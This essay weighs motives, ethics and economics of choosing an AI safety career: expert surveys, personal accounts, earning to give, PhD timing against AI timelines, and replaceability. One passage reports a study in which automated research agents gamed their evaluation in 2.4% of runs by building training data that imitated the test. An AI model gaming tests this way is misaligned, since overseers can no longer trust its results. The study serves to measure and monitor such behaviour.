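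Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, measured more directly how knowledge of the arguments relates to concern. Field sent the survey to 1,090 people with training or experience in machine learning, and 111 replied. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". At least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements, since the two shares add up to 120%. A person can consistently think that somebody should study a danger and that the people who talk about it most exaggerate it.

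Only 21% of the respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated. They were also less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29%, against 41% of the rest). Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature rather than from disagreeing with it.

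The data only weakly support this. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. It is also unclear which came first, since people who are already worried about the risks have more reason to read about them. About ten respondents were safety researchers, most of whom Field found through the fellowship that also funded the survey. They knew the terms and were far less inclined than the others to call the risks overstated, so they could have produced part of the correlation.

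A small experiment in the same survey tested whether reading an argument changes people's views. Each respondent read one short, randomly assigned passage and rated the same nine statements before and after. Three of the passages were a piece by Stuart Russell on alignment, an older warning by Bill Joy about technology in general, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a magazine article about the misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. Respondents found Russell's passage the most convincing. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but by too little to rule out chance.

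Arguments may still have an effect. Only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so a moderate effect could easily have gone unnoticed. The reading also took less than five minutes, whereas people who describe how they came to worry about AI usually describe a much longer process, with books, courses, friends and often years of doubt.

### Four people's accounts

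One man who began studying deep learning in 2013 believes he was among the first people to enter AI largely because they feared human extinction. Late in 2012 he was giving up on a career in music and considering graduate school in several subjects. He took an online course on neural networks taught by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the method, out of curiosity. Until then he had thought human-level AI was probably a century away. When he saw how well the networks recognised images and produced text, he changed his estimate to a couple of decades, and he decided in an afternoon to join a deep learning group.

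At the University of Montreal he expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, were looking forward to AI replacing humanity, or hadn't really thought about it. He found that the last was true of most of them. When he raised the subject, people mocked him and called him crazy, and he spent the next decade arguing with them.

He had worried about society and technology before he took the course. A student he met in 2007 had persuaded him that the creation of AI would be the most important event in history, and he had come to believe that competition might push people into replacing themselves with machines. The course made the danger seem near enough to base his choice of career on it.

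Irpan tells his story in nearly the opposite order and mentions the danger last. After eight years he had become one of the most senior people on his robotics team and wanted a change. He had considered leaving three years earlier, but then his puzzle team won a competition and had to write the next one. He also preferred reinforcement learning to the imitation methods that had largely replaced it in robotics, and he expected useful software agents to arrive before useful robots. In the early 2010s, he had found safety research too theoretical. He enjoyed the mathematics but doubted that any of it would matter, and he moved only once the field had plenty of experimental work that suited his skills.

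He reached his estimate of about 2% by asking in turn how likely it was that transformative AI would arrive, develop goals, seek power because of those goals, and succeed. He considers a 2% chance of disaster worth working on. He believes that companies will fix the faults that stop people from buying their products but may leave the harder ones alone. He describes the move as possibly temporary, and says he would reconsider it if progress in AI stalled.

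Duty is more prominent in *Brad Knox*, a profile on the Future of Life Institute's website. Knox is a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin whose doctoral work helped to pioneer reinforcement learning from human feedback, the approach behind the backflip experiment. He calls helping people to tell AI systems what they want "a moral imperative" and writes that he fears the consequences of misalignment as AI becomes more capable. He left industry for academia specifically to work on alignment, but he had already worked on related questions for years before reducing existential risk became an explicit aim. While working on self-driving cars, he found that a published scoring rule ranked a driving program that crashed 4,000 times as often as a drunk American teenager above one that stayed safely parked.

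The fourth person never came to hold the belief. She is a data scientist in Finland with a master's degree in computer science, and she joined a local effective altruism group in 2018. She liked the people and the method but found the talk of AI risk strange. At first she told others that she had not read enough to have an opinion, then that she was not talented enough to help, and then that other dangers mattered more. She eventually realised that she was avoiding the question, and decided to read until she either agreed or knew why she didn't.

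After finishing *Superintelligence*, she took AI risk less seriously, because some passages, including one about AIs built by aliens, made it hard to trust the rest. She liked Russell's *Human Compatible* much better. She then took an online course and noticed that in its discussions she had begun to act like a more confident person, who used the right terms and spoke of AI safety as something "we" should work on. This helped her take part but made it harder to work out what she believed. By 2022 she could explain why several easy solutions to alignment would fail, but she still had no settled view on how important the problem was.

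### Why these accounts cannot rank the motives

These four people name fear, duty, curiosity, a wish for change and a wish to belong. None of them names pay or status, although Irpan considered which skills would stay valuable, and the Finnish data scientist noticed that people she admired worked on AI risk. Pay and status probably had some influence, since the field offers both.

The motives researchers report can depend heavily on their audience, as a study of a neighbouring group shows. In *Optimists at Heart*, Cook (2022) examined why people do research on AI for games. He borrowed a sociologist's division of scientists' motives into money, prestige and intellectual satisfaction ("gold, ribbons and puzzles"). The researchers he surveyed rated personal interest highest of all motives, at an average of 4.7 out of 5. Yet he found no mention of it in the AI papers from one of the two conferences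 whose authors he surveyed. Those papers justified the research by the costs it might save, the business it might help or the new things it might make possible.

The desire to sell or license the research got the lowest score, 1.93. Cook warns that this may be too low, since earlier work found that many scientists dislike admitting to financial motives. He also asked about commercialisation rather than salary, and someone who doesn't want to start a company may still care a lot about pay. With only 27 replies, all from people in game AI, the scores can't be used as precise estimates for safety researchers. The difference between the survey and the papers is more useful, because it suggests that researchers adapt their stated reasons to the setting.

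The accounts that cite safety were also written for particular audiences. Knox was answering the question "Why do you care about AI Existential Safety?" for an organisation that campaigns on the subject, and few people would mention salary in reply. Irpan was writing for readers of a personal blog, where boredom with an old job is an acceptable reason to leave it. The two men's motives may therefore differ less than their accounts suggest.

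Even a completely honest account would not settle which motive mattered most. Irpan's reasons all favoured the same job, so he never had to choose between them. We would have to see people choose when their motives conflict, for instance between a dull project that seems useful and a fascinating one that seems dangerous. If Knox took a pay cut to move to a university, that suggests money was not decisive for him, but either duty or curiosity could have led him there. The published accounts are also a biased sample, because people who looked into AI safety and lost interest rarely write long essays about it, which makes the one from Finland unusually valuable.

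It would help to know the order of people's motives, because it might affect what they do later. Someone drawn mainly by the technical problems could move into capability research without feeling that anything had changed. A person motivated by fear would at least notice the conflict, but fear can also lead people to accept a plan because having any plan feels better than having none.

### Does the community create the belief?

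Ahmed and colleagues rely less on individual reasons in their explanation. They describe overlapping groups, with roots in effective altruism and the study of existential risk, that sustain one another through online forums, careers advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. A newcomer to such a community encounters the argument, the people who believe it and the job openings at about the same time. Grants then pay for some of the research, which gives later newcomers more to read. On this view, the motive comes partly from the community, however sincerely its recruits hold it.

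The Finnish data scientist's experience supports part of this. She had strong reasons to believe that AI is dangerous that had nothing to do with whether it is. She realised that if she came to agree, she would be joining an enormously important cause, with funding, admirable colleagues and a use for her degree. If she disagreed, she would have to wonder what else the movement had got wrong, and might have to leave it. She thought she would be happier if she could press a button and be convinced.

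She also asked friends who worried about AI what they had read before they were convinced. The most common answer was that they had always thought it important, and had started reading for that reason. If that is typical, the community grows at least as much by attracting people already inclined to worry as by persuading others. That would also fit Field's finding that a short passage changed few minds. But memory is unreliable here, since people who now hold a belief strongly may forget they ever lacked it.

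The early entrant to deep learning is harder to explain sociologically. When he joined his research group in 2013, there was little money or prestige in worrying about extinction, and his colleagues thought less of him for it. But he knew that people in obscure corners of the internet were making similar arguments, some of which he thought were good, so he was not entirely alone. Irpan went through an effective altruist phase between about 2015 and 2018 and now feels little attachment to the movement. He insists that the research field is separate from the community around it, and that thinking the research important does not commit him to the community's other beliefs.

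Much of the evidence about who is worried also comes from people with ties to the safety community. Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, helped pay for the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Gates presented the interviews in a talk that urged more work on alignment. Such ties could influence which questions researchers ask and how they interpret the answers. However, Zhang and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, which left them less room to choose a convenient result.

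Defenders of the field can answer that a belief can be true however someone came to hold it. A student who accepts the theory of evolution because her teachers and friends do is still right. The sceptics also have social reasons for their views. Before she had read anything on the subject, the Finnish data scientist was amused by people who feared a dangerous AI, because her professors and fellow students considered such fears a layman's mistake. If social influence discredited a belief, it would discredit her early doubts as much as her friends' alarm.

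The reply works for the truth of the belief, but the sociological account still affects how much weight agreement deserves. The data scientist found three people with machine learning backgrounds who had taken up AI safety, and all three said that *Superintelligence* had deeply influenced them. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately, because a mistake in the book could have misled them all. Similarly, a graduate who finds that everyone in her reading group is worried about AI still has to examine the argument herself.

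The data scientist first tried to reduce the pressure she felt to form a firm opinion. She asked her friends in the movement whether they would still want her around if she gave up on the question and treated AI risk as unimportant. They said they would, at least as long as she didn't actively work against AI safety. She concluded that the pressure had come from herself. She was still willing to change jobs if somebody convinced her, and planned to look for someone who would explain their own beliefs instead of sending her another link.

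## What does the literature on altruistic careers advise?

Some philosophers might have told the Finnish data scientist that she had to change jobs, though her friends never did. Norman Care argued in 1984 that, in a world with so many people in desperate need, service to others must come before self-realisation when someone chooses a career. Peter Unger argued in a 1996 book that comfortable people must give up much of what they have to save distant strangers, and suggested in passing that they could take well-paid work to have more to give. Few others had written on the subject when the Oxford philosopher MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, complained that his colleagues had neglected a decision that determines how a person spends some 80,000 hours.

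### Does anyone have to choose work for the good it does?

In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi uses "maximalist" for the view that people must choose whatever work does the most good overall. A maximalist who believed the estimates of lives saved by safety research would have to enter the field, or take other work that did more good, even if she hated it.

Cholbi rejects this view by comparing careers with marriage. Truman likes Stella, but marrying her would make him miserable. Stella adores him, and her family and friends all hope they will marry. More people would gain than lose, yet hardly anyone thinks Truman has to marry her. Cholbi explains that people decide who they will become when they marry or choose a career. He quotes Care, who wrote that a person "may be, in important part, one's career". But Care still thought that service should come first, so the observation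 does not settle the question. The stakes also differ, since the people whom a doctor or a safety researcher might have saved would die, whereas Stella's friends would be disappointed.

In Cholbi's other example, a biochemist named Gina is choosing between two jobs. She can do laboratory research that she would enjoy and that might lead to treatments for unpleasant but not deadly diseases, or she can lobby officials to approve a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. If she must always do the most good, she has to take the lobbying job, and when that drug is approved she has to take the next job like it, so she may never get back to the laboratory. Cholbi thinks she owes only her fair share, which is what she would have to do if everybody did their part. On this view, people with more luck and more options owe more, and someone whose job does little good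 can make up for it by volunteering or giving.

The two views disagree about neglected problems. Effective altruists see the small number of safety researchers as a reason to join them, because each newcomer adds more. For a maximalist, other people's neglect therefore increases one's duty to help. Cholbi denies this, and thinks it an advantage of his view that other people's selfishness cannot oblige anyone to be more selfless. Suppose making AI safe took 10,000 years of research, which a million people could share equally. Each would owe about four days. Almost none of them will do their share, so a person who stops after her four days leaves nearly all the work undone. Cholbi would admire her for continuing but would not say she had to.

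Bernard Williams's 1973 criticism of utilitarianism supports the same freedom on other grounds, and MacAskill notes that one could use it to defend a career with no altruistic purpose. Williams thought that a person's deepest projects give their life its point, and that it is absurd to expect them to drop those projects whenever a calculation favours something else. His argument defends a musician who doesn't want to retrain as an engineer, but it isn't a reason for someone to avoid AI safety if reducing the risk is already her own project.

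Career advisers mostly don't discuss whether people have a duty to do good through their work. Russ Roberts, host of the economics podcast EconTalk, asked Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, why anybody should care about doing good with a career. Todd began by saying that many people already do. MacAskill likewise considers only which work a person has most altruistic reason to choose, not whether they are obliged to choose it. Which work to choose is the more useful question for a graduate who fears AI, because she already wants to help.

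### Would she do more good by donating?

MacAskill argues that a person usually does more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary than by working at a charity, which is most people's idea of an ethical career. In his example, Sophie can work as a doctor in a poor country for $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 in another career, donate $100,000 and live on the same $50,000. Her donation would pay for two charity workers in her place.

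Money is also fungible, so Sophie can spend it on any cause, whereas she can only take a job that somebody offers her. MacAskill cites a finding that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. If Sophie would otherwise work for a median charity, she could donate half of one charity salary to the best programme and still do 30 times as much good. Her views on the best cause may also change over a 30-year career. A donor can switch from poverty to climate change by redirecting her payments, but an aid worker would have to retrain.

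MacAskill calls his conclusion the Weak Claim: it is typically better to give from a higher-paid but "morally innocuous" career than to work in the charity sector. A career is innocuous in this sense if there is no strong moral objection to it apart from its consequences. (He goes on to defend some controversial careers as well.) He guesses that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by donating:

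(2 workers funded × 10 times the effectiveness) ÷ 0.5 = 40

If Sophie hadn't taken the charity job, the charity would have hired someone else, and half the good would still have been done. Her contribution is therefore worth 0.5 of a job, while her donations achieve as much as twenty such jobs.

MacAskill thinks these figures are conservative, but the 10 applies only if Sophie can't get a job at one of the best charities. If she can, the 10 becomes 1 and the 40 becomes 4. A graduate who thinks AI safety is the most important cause, and who has an offer from the organisation she most admires, is in that position. Researchers may also cost more than charity workers. Suppose one costs $200,000 a year, so that her $100,000 pays for half of one. The sum is then (0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.5 = 1, and donating has no advantage. If the organisation can't find anyone else as good, she does more good by taking the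 job.

### Why advisers came to prefer direct work

In his calculation, MacAskill assumes that a charity with another $50,000 can hire another good worker. That was doubtful in AI safety by 2018, when Leike thought that trained people were much scarcer than money. A donation can't fill a vacancy if the team can't find someone with the right skills. Advisers who had first recommended earning to give therefore came to recommend direct work on AI to people who could do it.

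Todd still presents earning to give as an option, though now one among several, for people who suit a well-paid career that does no harm. His example is Fred Mulder, an Oxford student who considered social work but expected to be terrible at it. On holiday in Paris, Mulder found a chest of Picasso prints, bought them with his graduate stipend and resold them in Britain at a profit. He became an art dealer, gave money away for decades and founded a network of donors that has raised millions. Todd says Mulder has paid for tens of people to work at charities.

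Money can still be useful where staff are short. According to Qureshi, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff for one or two a quarter. At that rate, the projects would take four to eight years. Qureshi gives this as a reason to donate, but donations would help only if METR can find suitable people to hire.

The shortage also varies by skill. 80,000 Hours has surveyed organisations that it considers effective, and many said they most lacked operations staff, such as managers, accountants and recruiters. New researchers, meanwhile, face growing competition for places on programmes such as MATS. It may be nearly impossible for a donation to replace an experienced manager, but easier for it to replace a new graduate with the same skills as hundreds of other applicants.

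### Fit and career capital

These averages don't account for what a particular person is good at. Todd advises people to list several fulfilling options that would do good, then choose the one they would be best at. Fit can matter more than the choice of role. One published estimate of safety research assumed that a tenth of the workers produce nine-tenths of the benefit. If so, the average worker in that tenth does 81 times as much good as the average worker outside it, and someone who would be a mediocre researcher but an excellent manager should go into management.

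People often can't tell in advance what will suit them. Todd told EconTalk that young people asked about their passions mostly name sport, art and music, which provide only a couple of percent of jobs. He thinks satisfaction depends more on whether the work is engaging hour by hour, whether it helps others and whether colleagues are supportive. Jess Whittlestone, for example, wanted to stay in philosophy but couldn't see how to do much good there. She moved into evidence-based policy and then AI policy, which she went on to head at a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. By Todd's account, she finds the subject fascinating now that she knows it well. But Todd himself complains that too much careers advice consists of stories about successful people. Whittlestone's story has the same limitation, since his book doesn't include people who tried AI policy and hated it.

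Because fit is hard to predict, Todd recommends trying several paths, then building skills, and only then concentrating on the problem. Career capital can multiply a person's effect. Todd thinks somebody who has spent ten years rising through government might help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But career capital takes years to build, and Rodriguez doubts that people will have that long.

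### Five years of training, or an early start?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), the Oxford philosopher Ord explained why an hour of work can be worth far more in one decade than in another. He compared looking ahead to being nearsighted, because it is easier to see what would help when the danger is closer. Somebody who spends ten years working on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that another risk was greater, that policy mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. This is a reason to do specific research later.

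Other work is worth more if people do it early. Changing a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way, a student has longer to use a degree if she gets it young, and early recruits have more time to recruit others. Some research also has to be done in sequence, so it helps to start early, although Ord was least sure how much this mattered. He thought it plausible that specific research in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much.

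These guesses assumed that human-level AI was probably decades away. Ord used a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of it by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave even odds by 2050. That left about 25 to 35 years, easily enough time for a five-year PhD. In late 2026, those dates are only 13 to 23 years away, so by Ord's reasoning specialist work now deserves more weight. He expected this shift, and wrote that the best advice might change over the decades from building the movement to gathering flexible resources and then to technical research.

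Todd followed roughly that path. He stayed with movement building in 2015 and 2016, partly because a community can change its cause if the evidence changes, and turned to AI as he came to expect advanced AI sooner. He told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he almost wished he had switched earlier, since many who did are now senior in non-profits, safety teams and governments. So their early research built career capital even if it was poorly aimed. This comparison may leave out people who switched early and then left the field, since they are harder to count.

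In the same May 2026 interview, Todd described three scenarios for AI progress. In the fastest, companies build an automated AI researcher within a couple of years, and artificial general intelligence follows between about 2028 and 2030. In the middle scenario, shortages of computing power and other bottlenecks delay the automated researcher until the early 2030s. In the slowest, current methods stop yielding improvements and progress stalls, perhaps for several decades.

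Whether it is better to train first or start now depends on these dates. Suppose a person can do 1 unit of useful research a year now, or 3 units a year after a five-year PhD in which she produces nothing. If human research goes on mattering for T years, she produces T units by starting now and 3 × (T − 5) by training first, so training first produces more only if T is greater than 7.5. A student who began a PhD in autumn 2027 would break even in spring 2035, which is later than the dates in Todd's two faster scenarios.

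She doesn't know which scenario she is in, however, and it would be a mistake just to pick the likeliest. Suppose that she gives the three scenarios these invented lengths and probabilities:

| Years in which human research matters | Probability | Units if she starts now | Units if she trains first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40% | 3 | 0 |
| 7 | 40% | 7 | 6 |
| 25 | 20% | 25 | 60 |
| Expected total | | 9 | 14.4 |

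The PhD has a much higher expected total than starting now, although she thinks there is an 80% chance that it will turn out to be the wrong choice. She loses a few units by choosing it if time is short and gains 35 if time is long. If the two shorter cases stayed equally likely, starting now would have the higher expected total only if the chance of the long case fell below about 5%.

Todd notes that some people think the fastest scenario is the most dangerous, because the world would be least prepared, so work done for it is worth more. In the example, starting now becomes the better choice if a unit of work in the three-year scenario is worth more than 5.5 units in the others. Todd himself advises students to generally plan for a somewhat slower scenario than the fastest, while people with established careers, who have less to gain from more training, can concentrate on the fastest. He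 says the best year to aim for is when a person's rising ability crosses the falling value of each hour's work. More exactly, their effect peaks when the yearly percentage growth in their ability slows to match the yearly percentage fall in the value of their work.

The example also leaves out what people learn at work. If the person who starts now improves steadily to 3 units a year over ten years, the person who does the PhD never catches up. If she only reaches 2 units, the PhD breaks even after ten years instead of 7.5. Many PhD students also do useful research. If they produce half a unit a year during the degree, the break-even point falls from 7.5 years to 6.25.

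Shorter training carries much less risk. Todd says people can move into many policy, communications and operations roles within a couple of months, and 80,000 Hours now publishes a three-month guide to entering the field. If a six-month course raised someone's output from 1 unit a year to 1.5, she would make up for the work she missed within a year and a half of starting the course.

### How long will human research matter?

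Some of the best evidence that time is short comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude carries out. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reported that Claude "leads" 26% of that work, up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but it isn't fully autonomous in any of the measured areas.

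There is no agreed method for such measurements, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists the use of AI systems to judge AI-generated work as another difficulty. The share of tasks done by AI can also mislead, because the remaining tasks may be the ones that limit overall progress. The Decoder reported that checking code had become a bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of it. As long as checking remains a bottleneck, automation makes skilled human reviewers more valuable.

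METR then spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI use, but was very unsure of that share. The tests covered tasks that are easy to check, so they may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the years used for comparison. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed more than half of what METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster.

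The assessment doesn't settle how long is left. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi wrote that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human help, less than a year away. METR itself concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, but that the pace could increase further. In a reply quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised those two conclusions by writing that AI is speeding up the company's research, but that it is hard to say exactly how much.

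Ord is among those who expect a longer wait. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably won't set off an explosion in AI abilities, and that artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. He said this before METR published, and a doubled pace makes a long wait less likely, but it doesn't rule one out, because Todd's slowest scenario depends on whether companies can keep paying for more computing power. Anthropic has also described a future in which the trend stalls, though it considers that unlikely. If Ord is right, a PhD started now would probably be worthwhile.

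All of this concerns AI research in general, but the graduate needs to know when AI systems will be able to do safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested that more directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They took ten known faults, such as deception and flattery, that other researchers had already built tests for. For each fault, five copies of an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small language model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents saw one another's results and kept improving their methods for up to two days. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

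The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers, with an average of two and a half years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. The researchers worked on seven of the faults, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human one, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the chips used for training, and a researcher cost $150. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction.

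Chen and colleagues don't consider the comparison fair. The researchers couldn't improve their ideas by trial and error, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs the team monitored, for instance by building training data to imitate the test. Above all, people had already decided what counted as a fault and how to measure it. The study did not cover problems that lack such a test, like how to supervise a system whose work people can't check.

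A student who trains mainly to propose fixes for faults that others have already measured is therefore learning a skill that may soon be common. Learning to recognise a new danger, design a test for it and notice when an agent has cheated seems a safer use of five years, although nobody knows how long those skills will stay scarce either.

Automated research, often cited as a reason to hurry, is also a reason to put off some work. Ord pointed out in 2014 that some jobs would be easier with tools that did not yet exist. If agents will soon repeat a year of human experiments in a few days, doing those experiments by hand now adds little. The case for hurrying is strongest for work that has to come first, such as building the tests the agents will try to do well on and finding out how far to trust their results. Donors may also regain some of the advantage that MacAskill claimed for them. If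 $4 buys an hour of useful safety research, donors can fund more of it even when trained people are scarce, provided that somebody can still check the answers.

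## If someone else would take the job, how much does one person change?

When MacAskill compared charity work with donating, he assumed that half of the good Sophie did at a charity would have happened without her. His reason was replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if she had not taken the job. Sophie might save ten lives a week as a charity worker in a poor country. But charity jobs are competitive, so if she turns the job down, the charity will hire somebody else, who might save nine. Her counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens if she takes the job and what would have happened otherwise, is then only one life a week.

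The same reasoning also reduces the harm a person does by taking a job. MacAskill imagines Sophie as an engineer at a petrochemical company and says that if she refused the job, someone else would do it and the company would probably emit about as much carbon dioxide. A graduate who fears AI could say the same about a job building stronger models. Both arguments depend on the employer hiring someone nearly as good and on nothing changing elsewhere. MacAskill grants in a footnote that the real picture can be considerably more complex, but he leaves the complications aside.

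### Who fills the replacement's old job?

In his master's thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, Todd (2012) took up one of those complications. He calls the comparison between a worker and her replacement the Simple Analysis. It omits what he calls the Iteration Effect, in which the replacement leaves another post open, somebody else has to fill that one, and so on. His Sophisticated Analysis adds up the effects at every step of this chain.

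Taking a job can also change who gets other jobs. In an invented example, two charities each have one post. Sophie would save ten lives a week in either, Ben nine and Carla six. If Sophie takes a post, Ben gets the other, and together they save 19. If she declines, Ben and Carla get the posts and save 15. Sophie therefore adds four lives a week, the difference between her and Carla, rather than the one suggested by comparing her with Ben, who works either way.

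Baseball statisticians do something similar when they rate a player against the substitute his team would call up, rather than against the next-best player in the league. The comparison suits career choice because a graduate rarely knows who came second for a job, but often has a fair idea of what someone who barely gets into the field can do. She still has to decide which field to look at, because the chain of replacements may run through both AI safety research and software, and the weakest person in AI safety research may be far more skilled than the weakest person in software.

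The calculation also has to include what each person would do without the charity job. If Carla would take an ordinary job and donate enough to save two lives a week, then Sophie's taking the charity job saves six more lives a week, rather than four. But if Sophie would otherwise donate enough to save seven, she should turn the job down.

Todd then argued for a Dominance Thesis, which holds that consequences calculated this way typically settle which career is ethically preferable. He considered moral limits on harming people and the bad example a harmful job might set, but thought the consequences often outweighed them. Whether "someone else would do it" can excuse a wrong is a separate question from how much difference a person makes by doing it.

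### Does one more applicant create one more job?

Sophie's two charities had a fixed number of posts. In most labour markets the number can change, and 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) used a textbook model to estimate by how much. When one more person offers to do a kind of work, wages fall very slightly, so employers hire a few more people and some existing workers leave for other jobs.

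The size of each response depends on its elasticity, which is the percentage change in a quantity when the price changes by 1%. If employers hire 2% more people when wages fall by 1%, the elasticity of demand for labour is 2. If 1% of workers leave, the elasticity of supply is 1. The newcomer needs one place, so the new jobs and the departures must add up to one. They occur in proportion to the two elasticities, which gives:

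extra jobs = elasticity of demand ÷ (elasticity of demand + elasticity of supply)

| Labour market | Extra jobs from one more worker |
|---|---|
| Fixed number of posts | 0 |
| Supply twice as elastic as demand | 1/3 |
| Equal elasticities | 1/2 |
| Demand twice as elastic as supply | 2/3 |
| Employers hire everyone who is good enough | Close to 1 |

If 1,000 extra applicants would lead firms to create 500 jobs, each applicant adds half a job on average. Most employers will not notice one extra applicant, and a firm may wait until it has a good reason before it changes its plans, but some of those applicants must prompt a firm to hire more people.

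Under the model, one person's effect varies widely by profession. The number of training places for British barristers is nearly fixed, so a new applicant adds almost nobody to the bar. Bankers and consultants can easily move to other work, so a newcomer probably adds less than half a job. Charity workers often care a great deal about the sector and stay when pay falls, so a newcomer there may add more than half. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, contributed the point that people choose jobs for altruistic reasons as well as for money. This means that someone who turns down better pay to do safety research fills a position and also makes such research slightly cheaper for every employer.

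Some employers do not seem to fit the model. Kuhn, in *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, pointed to Jane Street, a trading firm that he said hired as many qualified people as it could find, so that someone who joins takes nobody's place. Christiano replied in the comments that the firm must have set its hiring bar somehow. He argued that as more people enter finance, the work becomes less profitable and the bar slowly rises, which keeps out someone who would have got in later. He expected the net effect to be much closer to the ordinary supply-and-demand answer, which Todd, in the same discussion, put at 0.2 to 0.8 of a job.

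Christiano's reply is convincing over a long period but less so over a short one. If a firm takes five years to notice that its field is crowded, a person who joins it for three may add a full worker during that time. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years should care more about the short period.

Economists cannot estimate these elasticities for most industries. They would need to see how employers respond to a change that affects only the supply of workers, and such changes are rare. In the studies that 80,000 Hours cites, estimates of the elasticity of the supply of nurses to a single hospital range from 0.1 to 3.8. If the elasticity of the supply of AI researchers could fall anywhere in that range, and the elasticity of demand were 1, one more researcher could add between about 0.2 and 0.9 of a job.

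An extra job is also worth less than an average one if the best opportunities have gone. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* estimates that a British doctor saves about 70 lives over a career, by dividing the benefits of medicine among the doctors who provide it. But existing doctors already treat the most urgent cases, so an extra doctor saves fewer. In its final estimate, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* finds that a 40-year medical career does roughly as much good as donating $20,000 to one of GiveWell's top charities. The estimates of lives saved by safety research mostly allow for these diminishing returns, but not all of them allow for the possibility that a person who takes a safety job adds less than one worker.

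### How good is the runner-up?

In MacAskill's example, the replacement was 90% as good as Sophie. The true figure depends on how widely ability varies, which Wiblin explored with simulated applicants in 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019). He first assumed that ability varies like height, with most people near the average and nobody many times above it. In a large pool, the best applicant was then only about 0.3 standard deviations ahead of the second. He then tried a lognormal distribution, in which a few people are far above the rest, as with incomes or academic citations. With this distribution, the gap between the top two grew as more people applied, because a larger pool was more likely to include someone exceptional.

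Wiblin concluded that in such jobs fierce competition makes the winner less replaceable. That is true of the amount of work an employer loses when its first choice says no, but not of the share of the winner's output that is lost. If the logarithm of ability has a standard deviation of 1, the runner-up among 100 applicants typically does about 70% as much as the winner, and among 1,000 about 75% as much. The absolute gap is still larger with 1,000 applicants because the winner is so much more productive. On the Simple Analysis, the winner should claim between a quarter and a third of what she produces, which is more than Sophie's tenth.

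Wiblin was very unsure which distribution fits real jobs. Doctors' output may be distributed more like height, and citations probably exaggerate how much researchers differ. People who would be terrible at a job rarely apply, and neither do people who could get a much better one, which narrows the gap. Employers also misjudge applicants. When Wiblin added such errors to the simulation, the gaps shrank, because the applicant who looks best is sometimes only the luckiest.

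Hiring in batches changes the answer again. In the lognormal simulation, the gap between the tenth- and eleventh-best applicants was a twentieth of the gap between the first and second. Suppose an AI company hires the ten best applicants and gives any spare place to the eleventh. If the tenth withdraws, the company loses almost nothing, but if the best withdraws, it loses the whole difference between first and eleventh. A graduate who only just got into a large intake is therefore much more replaceable than the best person in it.

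### Why 80,000 Hours withdrew the simple version

In its early days, 80,000 Hours used replaceability partly to defend harmful jobs. Its piece *The replaceability effect* asked whether someone could work in banking in order to donate, assuming for the sake of argument that banking did harm. By 2015 Todd thought readers were wrongly concluding that, because someone else would do the job anyway, the harm they did in it didn't matter and there was little point in joining a good charity.

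In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*, Todd argued that replaceability shows only that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, and that nobody knows by how much. An employer that loses its first choice may leave the post empty or settle for someone much worse, and the person who would have taken the job may do something useful elsewhere. Even if true impact is half of what it seems, someone in a very harmful job still does a lot of harm. Todd apologised that the organisation had sometimes presented a misleadingly simple view and had been slow to correct it, and he worried that it had put people off valuable jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours.

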